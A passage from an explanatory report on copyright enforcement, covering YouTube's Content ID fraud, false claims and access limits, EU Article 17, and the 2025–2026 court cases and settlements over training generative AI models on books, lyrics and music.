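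Gray and Suzor (2020), in *Playing with machines*, worked on a much larger scale, with data on 76.7 million YouTube videos. They trained a classifier to sort the videos into kinds of content where copyright removals are controversial, to compare removal rates. Their method can show which kinds of video are removed most often, but not whether a particular removal was justified. It also misses the more than 90 percent of claims that lead to monetization.

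Even copyright removals are hard to count. *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) described a sample of 83,676 videos in Germany and France. YouTube attributed many removals to "unknown reasons" or a deleted account, but the researchers argue that copyright was often indirectly behind these too.

### False claims and fraud

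Content ID can also match a song correctly and pay the wrong person. In late 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with collecting advertising money by posing as musicians' representatives, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* noted. The men had claimed more than 50,000 songs and taken about $23 million over several years, and both later pleaded guilty. They had got access to Content ID through a company that manages claims for other rights holders, as independent musicians do.

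The $23 million is about 0.2 percent of the $12 billion that Content ID had paid out by the end of 2024. It comes from one scheme that investigators discovered, so it is a poor guide to total fraud. This kind of fraud is easiest when the true owner is not in the database, because nobody files a competing claim. The independent recordings that Content ID often leaves unclaimed are therefore the most exposed.

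YouTube uses the risk of abuse to justify restricting access to Content ID. It says one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a false request through the public web form affects one or a few. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6 percent of web form requests to be likely false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools.

Research on takedown notices elsewhere supports the view that an open system attracts bad requests. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of them asking Google to remove links from its web search. In about 4 percent, the linked material was not the work the sender had named, and about another 28 percent raised clear doubts about their validity. Most of the requests came from automated systems run by large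 rights holders or their agents, so amateurs were not the only careless senders. These senders mostly searched for text such as titles. Content ID compares the sound itself, which should lead to fewer misidentified works. The 2.1 percent in the 2026 audit fits that expectation, although the two studies covered very different material.

In a case from November 2026, Samantha Shokin's video of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, came down after a false complaint from Media Nov Records, which was later withdrawn, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) points out that her recording was five years old, while the company had existed only since the previous year. Comparing these dates would have raised doubts. The complaint appears to have been an ordinary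 removal request, so restricting access to Content ID did not protect her.

People also file false complaints to silence critics, with no interest in the money. In *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, an EFF article, Trendacosta (2026) argues that takedown notices and Content ID both give companies and public figures an easy way to remove speech they dislike. YouTube reports the same abuse, including attempts by political actors to censor speech.

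Opening Content ID to everyone would let more musicians protect their work, but it would also let in more false claims. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest separating matching from enforcement, which the system now combines. Small rights holders could get wide access to matching to find copies of their songs, while YouTube would demand stronger proof of ownership before anyone could block a video or take its revenue. That would have made the $23 million fraud harder. The checks would also cost money, and YouTube has little financial reason to pay for them because it shares in the revenue from a monetized video whoever claims it.

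## Filtering duties and market concentration

YouTube decides who may use Content ID and does not sell it to other sites. Critics of upload filters say that this concentrates power, a complaint that covers several different problems: a few thousand rights holders make nearly all the claims, a few platforms host most of the video, and very few companies sell matching software to everyone else. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, opening Content ID to every musician would not help a rival video site afford its own filter.

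### Who can make claims

In 2025, 4,454 rights holders used Content ID and made 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on YouTube, according to TorrentFreak. Another 295,531 people and companies requested removals through the web form, which is open to anyone. The average Content ID user made about 562,000 claims that year. Web form users averaged about ten requests each in 2024, based on totals in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

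These averages make the system look more exclusive than it is. Software makes nearly all Content ID claims, so one very popular song can generate huge numbers of them with no further work by its label. A single Content ID user may also be a distributor acting for thousands of musicians. A more important problem is that many owners without direct access apparently still can't get their works protected, since the system claims a much smaller share of independent labels' recordings than of the major labels'.

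By YouTube's count, the number of rights holders with access to Content ID fell from more than 9,000 at the end of 2022 to 7,626 by 2025. The company reviews its partners and may move those that no longer need automatic claims to a simpler tool, such as the Copyright Match Tool. Access to that tool grew from over 2.5 million channels in December 2022 to over 3 million a year later, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*.

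The Copyright Match Tool looks for copies of videos that a channel posted first, or that YouTube has already removed at the owner's request. For each match, the owner can leave the copy up, write to the uploader or ask for its removal, but cannot claim the advertising money. YouTube therefore lets far more people find copies of their videos than earn money from them, which is close to the separation of matching from enforcement that Arnórsson and colleagues recommend.

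To get access to Content ID, a rights holder must show that people frequently repost its work, that it understands copyright and that it has the staff to run the system. YouTube looks mainly at the applicant's record of valid removal requests, and rejected applicants can reapply after 90 days. These conditions suit a film studio, but a composer whose pieces play in the background of a few dozen videos will struggle to build such a record because she first has to find the videos.

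YouTube refers people like her to a public directory of service providers, which have Content ID access and manage rights for others. A provider delivers the composer's reference files, sets the policy, answers disputes and passes on the advertising money minus its cut. Suppose it charges $5 a year for each song and keeps 20 percent of the revenue. Content ID pays out roughly 70 cents per claim on average, so she would need nine claims a year on a song to break even. She would probably need more, since videos with obscure music tend to have fewer viewers.

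### *Schneider v. YouTube*

In 2020 the jazz composer Maria Schneider and a company called Pirate Monitor sued YouTube for denying most copyright owners access to Content ID. They argued that YouTube gave "powerful" owners automatic matching, while "ordinary" owners had to search the site by hand and report the same film or song each time somebody reposted it.

Neither plaintiff was a good example of an excluded owner. Pirate Monitor, which held rights in foreign films, complained that YouTube had refused it access. YouTube investigated and said there was little doubt that Pirate Monitor or its agents had uploaded clips of the films and then sent takedown notices for them. YouTube countersued, and Pirate Monitor dropped its claims.

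Schneider's music was already in Content ID, according to YouTube. A publisher that half-owned her management company had licensed her catalog to YouTube in 2014, and YouTube produced emails as evidence that she knew the publisher used Content ID to monitor her works. Schneider said nobody had told her about the license. Her contract required her written approval for any license, and the court found no evidence that anyone had asked for it. If her account is right, a copyright owner's works can be in Content ID without the owner's knowledge, on terms an intermediary chose.

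In *Schneider et al v. YouTube, LLC et al* (2023), Schneider and two new co-plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of all copyright owners in the same position. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in May 2023. The plaintiffs had proposed to prove ownership and infringement by pointing to takedown notices that YouTube had acted on, but Donato replied that a takedown is only an allegation. YouTube received about two million requests through its web form in half a year and mostly used software to check that they were complete. Its staff consulted lawyers about fair use only 50 to 100 times a month. A court would therefore have to examine each owner's contracts separately, which could take a long time. Uniglobe, a film company that had joined the suit, had granted more than 50 licenses covering its works, for example.

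The Ninth Circuit declined to hear an appeal, and the plaintiffs dropped the case in June 2023, the day before the trial (Cooke, 2023, *Long-running YouTube Content ID lawsuit collapses following class action decision*). They cannot bring it again. Donato's ruling had let YouTube respond to three plaintiffs' particular complaints and avoid a wider argument about what it owes small copyright owners. No court has decided that question against YouTube, so the Second Circuit's ruling in the Viacom case, which let YouTube limit access to its search tools, still stands.

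### Who sells matching software

Online services interviewed for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* described a market with two main systems, Content ID and Audible Magic. They said Google had signaled that it would license Content ID to other companies but then backed away, leaving Audible Magic to dominate sales. Vobile sells a competing service. Vimeo built its own system on Audible Magic's technology but kept control over which videos to block.

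The algorithm is probably the easiest part of a filter for a newcomer to replace. Wang published Shazam's method in 2003, and Echoprint, an open-source program, recognizes recordings by their sound. But a filter also needs reference files, and rights holders decide who gets them. When the file host 4shared adopted Echoprint, large industry groups, including the record labels' federation IFPI, reportedly refused to supply fingerprints. Rights holders would rather deliver their files to a vendor that many platforms use, and platforms want the vendor with the most files. A new vendor therefore starts at a disadvantage even if its software is just as good.

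A legal duty to filter would bring more customers to companies that sell filtering technology. One of them, Audible Magic, lobbied for the duty the European Union was drafting, according to Techdirt's *There Was Heavy Tech Lobbying On Article 13*.

### The argument that filters protect incumbents

Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, warned the US Senate that changing the law to target Google and Facebook would ensure that "only Facebook, Google and pirate sites survive". She said most services don't need expensive filters and can't get them. Pluralistic's *‘Stay Down’ rules reinforce monopoly* argues that YouTube and Facebook supported the EU's filtering proposal because it would shut out competitors. YouTube's support is doubtful, since its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, urged creators in 2018 to oppose the draft, but the rule could still have protected YouTube from competitors.

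Writing matching software costs about the same whether a site receives a thousand videos a day or a million, so a large platform pays far less per video.

| Service | What matching cost |
|---|---|
| YouTube | $60 million by 2014 and about $100 million by 2018 |
| SoundCloud, a music-sharing site | More than €5 million to build a system, plus seven full-time staff to maintain it |
| Medium-sized file hosts | $10,000 to $50,000 a month to license Audible Magic |
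| A site receiving fewer than 5,000 songs a month | Less than €900 a month to license Audible Magic |

Google gave the 2014 figure to Congress, and SoundCloud reported its own costs to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission used the lowest price, which covers only audio, to argue that filtering would cost startups very little. All the figures are at least eight years old. The license fees also don't include the cost of connecting the software to a site.

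Renting a filter costs a large platform more than building one, but it costs a small platform less. Audible Magic's cheapest package, at €900 a month for 5,000 songs, works out to 18 cents a song. YouTube's users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about 1.6 billion videos a year if the average one lasts ten minutes. Checking them at 18 cents each would cost about €280 million a year, well over twice what YouTube had spent on Content ID by 2018, though Audible Magic would offer a customer of that size a discount. A site with annual revenue of €100,000 would spend almost 11 percent of it on the cheapest package.

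Vendors negotiate prices. Techdirt described a file host that paid $10,000 to $12,000 a month for filtering in 2011 and later got a lower rate based on how much material the filter flagged. A streaming company told Techdirt that Audible Magic had quoted it $30,000 to $60,000 a month.

A site with little infringement gains little from a filter, even at a modest fee. Kickstarter, where people raise money for creative projects, had hosted more than 338,000 projects by early 2017. In 2015 it received copyright notices about 215 projects and removed 78. A filter for pictures, sound and video would have cost far more than those removals were worth, and staff would still have had to check the matches.

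The second part of the argument is that requiring a "reasonable" filter for the safe harbor would create legal uncertainty, because a company might not learn whether its filter was good enough until the end of a trial. Napster said in 2001 that it was blocking 99.4 percent of infringing files, but it closed after the judge insisted that it block all of them. In 2016 Sony's music business told the U.S. Copyright Office that a filter that lets through a single copy has in practice failed. Google can afford years of litigation over whether a filter is reasonable, but Veoh went bankrupt while winning a case over a clearer standard.

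A rights holder's lawyers spend about as much time on a license for a tiny site as on one for a large site, and the tiny site has little revenue to share. A filter without licenses can only block uploads, so users who want popular songs in their videos will go to a platform that has both a filter and licenses.

### How much of YouTube's lead do filters explain?

YouTube pulled ahead of its rivals in 2006, the year before it launched video matching, so filters can't explain how it got ahead. By then it had a strong network effect, with its videos attracting viewers and its audience attracting more creators. The creators EFF interviewed complained at length about Content ID but believed they had to be on YouTube. A rival without a filter would have spared them the copyright claims but could not have offered them the same audience.

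Google's ownership mattered as well. It gave YouTube an advertising business, cash for licenses and enough money to outlast Viacom.

The price of a filter did not keep every competitor out either. MySpace and dozens of other sites adopted Audible Magic, though none of them caught up with YouTube. Most US services have no filter, since the law does not require one. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, by Urban and colleagues, found that only nine of the 29 services interviewed used any automated enforcement, and some of those automated only their handling of notices.

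Music and video services felt less free to choose whether to filter. One told the researchers that it could not see how to manage the legal risk in the long run without filtering. None thought it could match Google's investment, and several saw the cost of building or licensing a filter as a barrier to entry that would strengthen the largest companies. These services have an interest in avoiding a mandate, but they would also have to pay for one.

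TikTok is the best evidence against the claim that filters kept new competitors out of the market. ByteDance launched it abroad in 2017, ten years after Content ID, and it passed a billion monthly users in 2021. But ByteDance was already rich, and it bought an established rival, Musical.ly, to speed up TikTok's growth. TikTok's success shows only that filtering did not stop a wealthy entrant, and is weak evidence about small startups. Licensing caused TikTok more trouble than matching did. In early 2024, Universal withdrew its music from the platform for about three months in a dispute over terms.

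The evidence supports a weaker version of the entrenchment argument. Filters probably had little to do with YouTube's dominance, and they are a minor expense for any company able to challenge it globally. A duty to filter would most burden medium-sized services and sites with little infringement. These are unlikely to replace YouTube, but they give users and creators alternatives.

### Article 17 of the EU copyright directive

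European Union law comes close to imposing a duty to filter. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive applies to services whose main purposes include storing large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users, and that organize and promote it for profit. The directive exempts nonprofit encyclopedias, open-source software platforms and online marketplaces, among others.

Article 17 starts from a different premise than the US safe harbor. A platform that shows users' uploads to the public is itself using the works and needs permission from their owners. If it has no permission, it is liable unless it can show that it did all of the following:

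- made best efforts to get a license;
- made best efforts to block specific works for which the owners had supplied the necessary information, such as reference files;
- removed works promptly on notice and made best efforts to stop them from coming back.

The platform must prove its own diligence, whereas in the United States, under the Vimeo decision, the copyright owner must prove what the platform knew.

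Under Article 17, a platform's efforts to block works must meet "high industry standards of professional diligence", though the article does not mention filters. This helps incumbents, because the largest platforms' systems are bound to influence what counts as a high standard. To offset this, the directive requires courts to consider a service's size and audience and the cost of suitable tools.

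Companies face lighter duties if their services have been available in the EU for less than three years and their annual turnover is below €10 million. The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) explains how these duties grow with a company's audience.

| Duty | New and small, up to 5 million visitors a month | New and small, more than 5 million visitors a month | All other covered services |
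|---|---|---|---|
| Seek licenses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove works on notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep notified works from returning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Block works using owners' information, before any notice | No | No | Yes |

The lighter regime ends after a service's first three years, however small the service still is. A four-year-old site with €500,000 in turnover has the same list of duties as YouTube, and only the general rule on proportionality protects it. Germany therefore went further and presumes, unless someone shows otherwise, that services with turnover under €1 million do not have to block uploads.

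### What the Court of Justice and Germany added

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down Article 17's duties to block works and prevent them from being uploaded again, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering everything users posted. In *Poland v. Parliament* (case C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the Court agreed that large platforms had no practical alternative to automatic recognition tools and that checking uploads this way limits freedom of expression. It still upheld Article 17 because of the safeguards in its text.

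The most important safeguard is a duty not to block lawful uploads. Platforms must achieve this result, whereas they need only make best efforts to block infringing uploads. The Court concluded that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. It also held that a platform does not have to block an upload if it would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that the upload was unlawful. Users must have a fast complaint procedure in which people review the decision to block.

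Taken literally, this ruling is hard to reconcile with content matching, because Content ID can recognize the tune in a parody but cannot identify the video as a parody. A platform can follow the ruling only by limiting automatic blocking to clear cases, such as a whole film or song with nothing added, and leaving doubtful matches online until someone has reviewed them.

Germany included a rule of this kind in a law that took effect on August 1, 2021. A platform must presume that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material, and either the excerpt is within a set limit or the uploader marks the use as legally permitted. The limits are 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, and 125 kilobytes of a picture. The platform must leave such an upload online while it considers a complaint from the rights holder.

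Under this law, the music critic whose review contains a minute of Franklin's recording is over the 15-second limit, but if she marks the excerpt as a quotation, the review stays up. If the label complains, the platform must decide within a week. To get the review blocked sooner, the label must be a trusted rights holder, have a person, not just software, check it, and declare that the presumption of lawfulness does not hold and that the upload significantly harms the recording's commercial value. On YouTube in the United States, by contrast, if the label chose to block the review, it would be offline from the start and the critic would have to appeal.

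The German rule has drawbacks. An uploader can mark a pirated clip as a quotation, and 15 seconds is long enough to show the winning goal of a football match. Platforms must pay for uses that the law presumes to be lawful, so authors get some money even when the clips stay up.

### What Article 17 has changed so far

Hundreds of thousands of people protested against Article 17, which opponents predicted would lead to mass censorship. Paul Keller had earlier argued that overblocking was real, but in *Article 17*, a 2024 blog post published by Wolters Kluwer, he concludes that it is "extremely marginal". He found no sign that Article 17 had made platforms use automated detection more widely, and the largest platforms were already using it.

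His main evidence is the direct appeal that YouTube introduced for blocked videos in September 2022, probably in response to laws like Germany's. Uploaders filed 94,343 of these appeals in the second half of 2023, when there were 1.02 billion claims. About 45 percent failed, and the rest suggest that around 50,000 blocks, or 0.005 percent of all claims, were unjustified.

That percentage understates wrongful blocking, because rights holders chose to monetize more than 90 percent of claims, and those videos could not be wrongly blocked. Unjustified blocks make up about 0.05 percent of the remaining tenth of claims. That rate is still small, but it counts only uploaders who used the direct appeal, and many people never challenge a claim. Keller acknowledged that his figures came from selective reporting by one platform. YouTube's reports also don't measure any effect on smaller services.

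Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) found more reason for concern. Their paper, *Mandate to overblock*, compared YouTube in Germany and France, where Article 17 took effect about four months apart. In 2022, they checked which videos had disappeared from a sample that other researchers had collected before either country changed its law. Removals in the categories most prone to copyright disputes differed significantly between the two countries. The diversity of available content, measured by genre, number of videos and subscribers, fell in both countries, but more in Germany.

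This is weak evidence about the effects of Article 17. Four months is a small difference in a three-year comparison, and YouTube could have changed its rules for both countries at once. Germany also protects uploaders more strongly than France, so if the law were causing removals, we might have expected the opposite result. The study shows that the range of available videos shrank while the new rules were coming in, but many things besides copyright could have caused that.

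YouTube still accounts for most of the visible enforcement. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, it reported more than 946,000 intellectual property decisions to the EU's moderation database in the 30 days before July 27, 2024, more than any other very large platform. That count reflects YouTube's size and reporting practices as much as its strictness.

Article 17's clearest effect may have been on users' rights. To overcome opposition, legislators required every member state to allow caricature, parody and pastiche on these platforms. Only nine countries had fully adopted that exception before the directive, by Keller's count, but by 2024, 23 of the 26 countries that had implemented the directive had fully adopted it. Countries still apply the exception differently. *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026), from COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain, describes its harmonization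 as limited.

Nobody has measured whether Article 17 achieved its original purpose of helping rights holders earn more, or whether it kept new platforms out. The European Commission came closest in 2024, when it examined the lighter regime for startups. Most member states that answered its questions knew of no service that qualified, and only one had identified any. French officials searched for platforms covered by Article 17 and found large ones but no small new ones. Rights holders and their representatives named six services that might qualify.

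The scarcity of small new services could mean that filtering duties discouraged people from starting them, as the entrenchment argument holds, or that network effects had closed the market years before. A simpler explanation is that nobody keeps a list of such services, as several governments told the Commission. The Commission also consulted rights holders, platforms and their representatives directly, and the 37 replies included one from an organization representing startups and none from a platform. Rights holders complained that startups rarely approached them about licenses, and only one collecting society, which licenses works on behalf of many owners, reported negotiating with a service that clearly qualified. This supports the suspicion that licenses go mainly to companies with revenue, though the evidence comes from very few respondents.

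The directive requires the Commission to review all of Article 17, but not before June 7, 2026. The Commission opened a call for evidence on May 18, with an external study to follow (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). In July it told the European Parliament that it was still preparing the review (European Commission, 2026). Szczepanski's *Copyright* (2026) reported that Brussels did not want to reopen such a contentious text and preferred a separate initiative on generative AI, live piracy and payments to performers.

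## Generative AI's copyright disputes and licences so far

Section 512 and Article 17 both deal with companies whose users upload other people's work. A company that trains a generative model can't attribute its copying to users, because it chooses which books, songs and videos to collect and copies them onto its own machines. Like YouTube, AI developers grew by using unlicensed material, were sued, and then signed licences with some of the largest copyright owners. But because they make the copies themselves, the comparison is imperfect at each of these stages.

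### A copy that no one can take down

YouTube argued for seven years that its staff had not known about particular clips. That defense would do little for an AI developer, since the safe harbor covers only what users store. A company that copies a work itself can be liable even if it did not know the work was in the material it copied. Its knowledge mainly affects the damages.

Notice and takedown is also hard to apply to a trained model. Suppose Aretha Franklin's label learns that an AI music company trained its model on her recording, and sends a notice. The company can delete the audio file, but that doesn't change the model. Training blended the recording's effect with that of millions of others, so the company can't pick out the parameters that came from it and remove them. To be sure of removing the recording's influence, the company would have to retrain the model without it, which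 can cost tens of millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on a work. However, testers can often still recover some of what these methods were meant to remove.

A copyright owner can still sue an AI developer for copying and using a work after the developer deletes the training file. By contrast, when YouTube removed a clip after receiving a notice, it kept its safe harbor and owed the owner no damages. A US court may order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include a trained model if the model contains copies of the works. German and British judges have disagreed about whether models contain such copies.

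Owners also had less chance to tolerate the copying. Viacom's marketers could open YouTube, see how many people had watched a *Daily Show* clip and leave it up for the publicity. The law firm Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* notes that most AI developers keep the exact contents of their training data secret. Many authors learned only from lawsuits or leaked lists that a company had used their books, and the training had brought them no publicity. Their earlier silence is therefore even weaker evidence of consent than Viacom's was.

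Some developers' attitude resembled that of the early video platforms, though. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", according to the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in the AI music company Suno, told Rolling Stone in 2024 that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started out with record label deals.

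### Who answers for what users generate

AI outputs look more like the videos on YouTube, because a user asks for them. If a chatbot prints the full lyrics of a song and a court decides that the user made the copy, then under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* the company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to infringe. Clifford Chance expects that intent to be hard to prove for general-purpose chatbots.

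The Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability. The Congressional Research Service explains that an appeals court had already cleared Cox on that ground because it charged a flat monthly fee regardless of what its customers did online, and so did not profit directly from piracy. Chatbot subscriptions are often flat too, but an AI company controls its outputs much more closely than an internet provider controls downloads. If people pay for a video generator because it can draw famous characters, the company also profits more directly from infringement than Cox did.

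Rights holders would rather prove that the company itself made the copy. Anthropic is contesting this point in a suit that Concord and other music publishers brought over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 motion, Anthropic acknowledged training Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works, but argued that users cause any lyric outputs. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2008, holding that a cable company's customers made the recordings on its remote video recorders because they pressed the button. Those customers chose which program to copy, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a sad song about rain and receives another writer's lyrics did not choose to copy anything.

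The judge has not yet settled the matter. At a hearing in October 2026 she seemed open to the view that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reported that at a later hearing she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. In November a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs against Anthropic and Amodei, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* noted that the publishers can amend their complaint.

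Some chatbots look up web pages while answering and repeat parts of them. This kind of output fits the older model fairly well because each page has an owner and an address, and the company can stop fetching it at any time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in a brief in the suits against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that training was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

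### Where the courts stand in December 2026

No US appeals court has yet ruled on the training of a generative model. The main decisions so far have reached different conclusions.

| Case | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence the authors presented | Covers only the 13 authors who sued |
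| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, England, November 2025 | An image model is not a copy of the photographs used to train it | Getty dropped its training claim before judgment |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | A language model had memorized song lyrics and so contained copies | Under appeal |
| *GEMA v. Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Training, the model and its outputs all infringed | Not final |
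| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a rival legal search tool was not fair use | Early appeal on two questions |

The two California judges, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, ruled two days apart, and both found training highly transformative, meaning its purpose was very different from that of the original books. People read a novel for pleasure or instruction, while Meta's Llama model can write emails, translate or draft computer code. The judges disagreed about market harm. The authors complained that models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more rivals, which copyright law does not prevent.

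Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought this harm, known as market dilution, would make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases, but Meta won because the authors presented no evidence of it. They also couldn't show that Llama repeated their books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract memorized text and never got more than 50 tokens from any of the books.

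Market dilution has no counterpart in the YouTube disputes, where every clip Viacom complained about was a copy of one of its programs. If a romance novelist's sales fall because readers can buy thousands of generated romances, those books may not contain a single sentence of hers, which would leave no copy for her to report or for matching software to detect. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, objects that copyright gives rights to individual authors and is a poor fit for such speculative collective harms. He filed the brief in the OpenAI litigation in support of neither side, though most of its arguments favor fair use.

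The appeals court ruling against ROSS Intelligence concerned a much narrower product, a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. ROSS's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages ranked by how well they answered it. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that the judge called the use "minimally transformative at best".

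The court stressed that ROSS's software created no new text. Copyright lawyers still expect the pending AI suits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Publishers can use the ruling to argue that training is only an intermediate step, and that judges should look at what the finished product competes with. A chatbot that answers the same question as a news article is closer to ROSS than one that helps a student with algebra, even if both run on the same model.

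Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will probably be the next to address the question. He is hearing suits that authors, The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and both sides asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. One, from the US government, supports fair use. The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works, by Rijo's account. Even at the minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion, though Stein has already narrowed some claims and might count a collection of articles as a single work.

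Licenses could also work against OpenAI in court. Fair use depends partly on harm to the market, and an owner can argue that lost license fees are part of that harm. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular because it assumes the owner was entitled to charge for that use. But a federal appeals court whose decisions bind Stein has counted lost fees where a working market for licenses existed. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues that robust markets for AI training licenses exist. Sag replies that developers buy some of these licenses to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit, and that such deals don't show that there is a broader market. YouTube could sign a deal with Warner in 2006 without weakening its safe harbor, whereas each license an AI developer signs gives other owners evidence that it could have paid them too.

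The European cases depend partly on whether a model contains the works. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce lyrics almost word for word. The Munich court concluded that the models stored the lyrics, much as a compressed music file stores a recording with some loss of detail. In London, the High Court found that Stability AI's image model did not store its training images and saw no evidence that it had memorized any particular photograph. The two courts disagree somewhat about the law, but they also had different evidence. A model can memorize a famous lyric that appears on thousands of websites and retain almost nothing of a single stock photo.

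The ruling against Suno went further, finding infringement in the training, in the memorized copies inside the model, in offering the model to the public, and in its outputs. GEMA chose six songs for the case, including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", and Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. Because Suno had trained in the United States, the judges spent 30 pages on American fair use law. They found that Suno had scraped the songs from YouTube by bypassing its download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno must disclose information about its profits, but the court has not yet set damages.

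European Union law lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out by reserving its rights in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice. Early rulings and the EU's AI Act treat AI training as included. Courts have been strict about how owners opt out. An appeals court in Hamburg held that a reservation written in ordinary language did not count, given the technology of late 2021, and a court in Amsterdam rejected one that blocked only certain named bots. Opting out after a model has been trained affects only later models, whereas an owner who has tolerated a clip on YouTube can still have it removed years later.

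### The price of a pirated book

The largest payment so far came from a case that Anthropic had partly won. Alsup had ruled that training was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but he refused to excuse the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept as a general library. He then let three authors sue on behalf of the owners of nearly half a million books, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion. The settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

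The settlement list has 482,460 books, so the payment is about $3,109 per book. If lawyers and administrators took a fifth, $2,487 would remain. A novelist who splits that evenly with her publisher, the default for trade books, would receive about $1,240.

The gross figure is roughly four times the $750 statutory minimum and 2 percent of the $150,000 maximum. If a jury had awarded the maximum for every book on the list, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, so the settlement cost less than 1 percent of its value. Google's 2007 offer to Viacom, by contrast, was more than a third of what Google had paid for YouTube.

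Anthropic paid copyright owners to settle claims only over its past copying and use of the listed books. It had to destroy the pirated files and received no license for future training. The owners also kept any claims about what Claude produces. By contrast, Warner's 2006 deal with YouTube was mainly meant to let users keep adding Warner's songs to their videos.

The group claim was possible because lawyers could check the pirate libraries' catalogs against the US copyright register. Judge Donato had refused to let Maria Schneider sue YouTube on behalf of all excluded owners because each owner's claim needed separate proof. Owners can therefore sue as a group more easily when a company copies a whole library at once than when a platform's users copy individual clips.

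Many authors still got nothing. A book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and had been registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it (with a short grace period). The number of books on the list is about 7 percent of the number of copies downloaded, partly because of duplicates but also because the rule excluded many unregistered foreign and self-published books.

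Alsup's ruling suggests that the next developer could obtain books much more cheaply by buying and scanning them. At an assumed $20 each, one copy of every book on the list would have cost about $9.6 million before scanning, if all were available for sale. An author would earn at most one ordinary royalty from each purchase.

### Sora 2, from opt-out to closure

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 was the closest parallel to YouTube's early days. OpenAI launched it on September 30, 2025, with an app in which users made short videos from written prompts and shared them in a feed. The Wall Street Journal had reported the day before that film studios and other copyright owners would have to ask OpenAI to keep their characters out. The newspaper also said that OpenAI did not plan to accept a blanket request covering everything a studio owned, and was sending talent agencies a link for reporting violations.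 Living people had stronger protection, since the app was meant to use their faces only if they had agreed.

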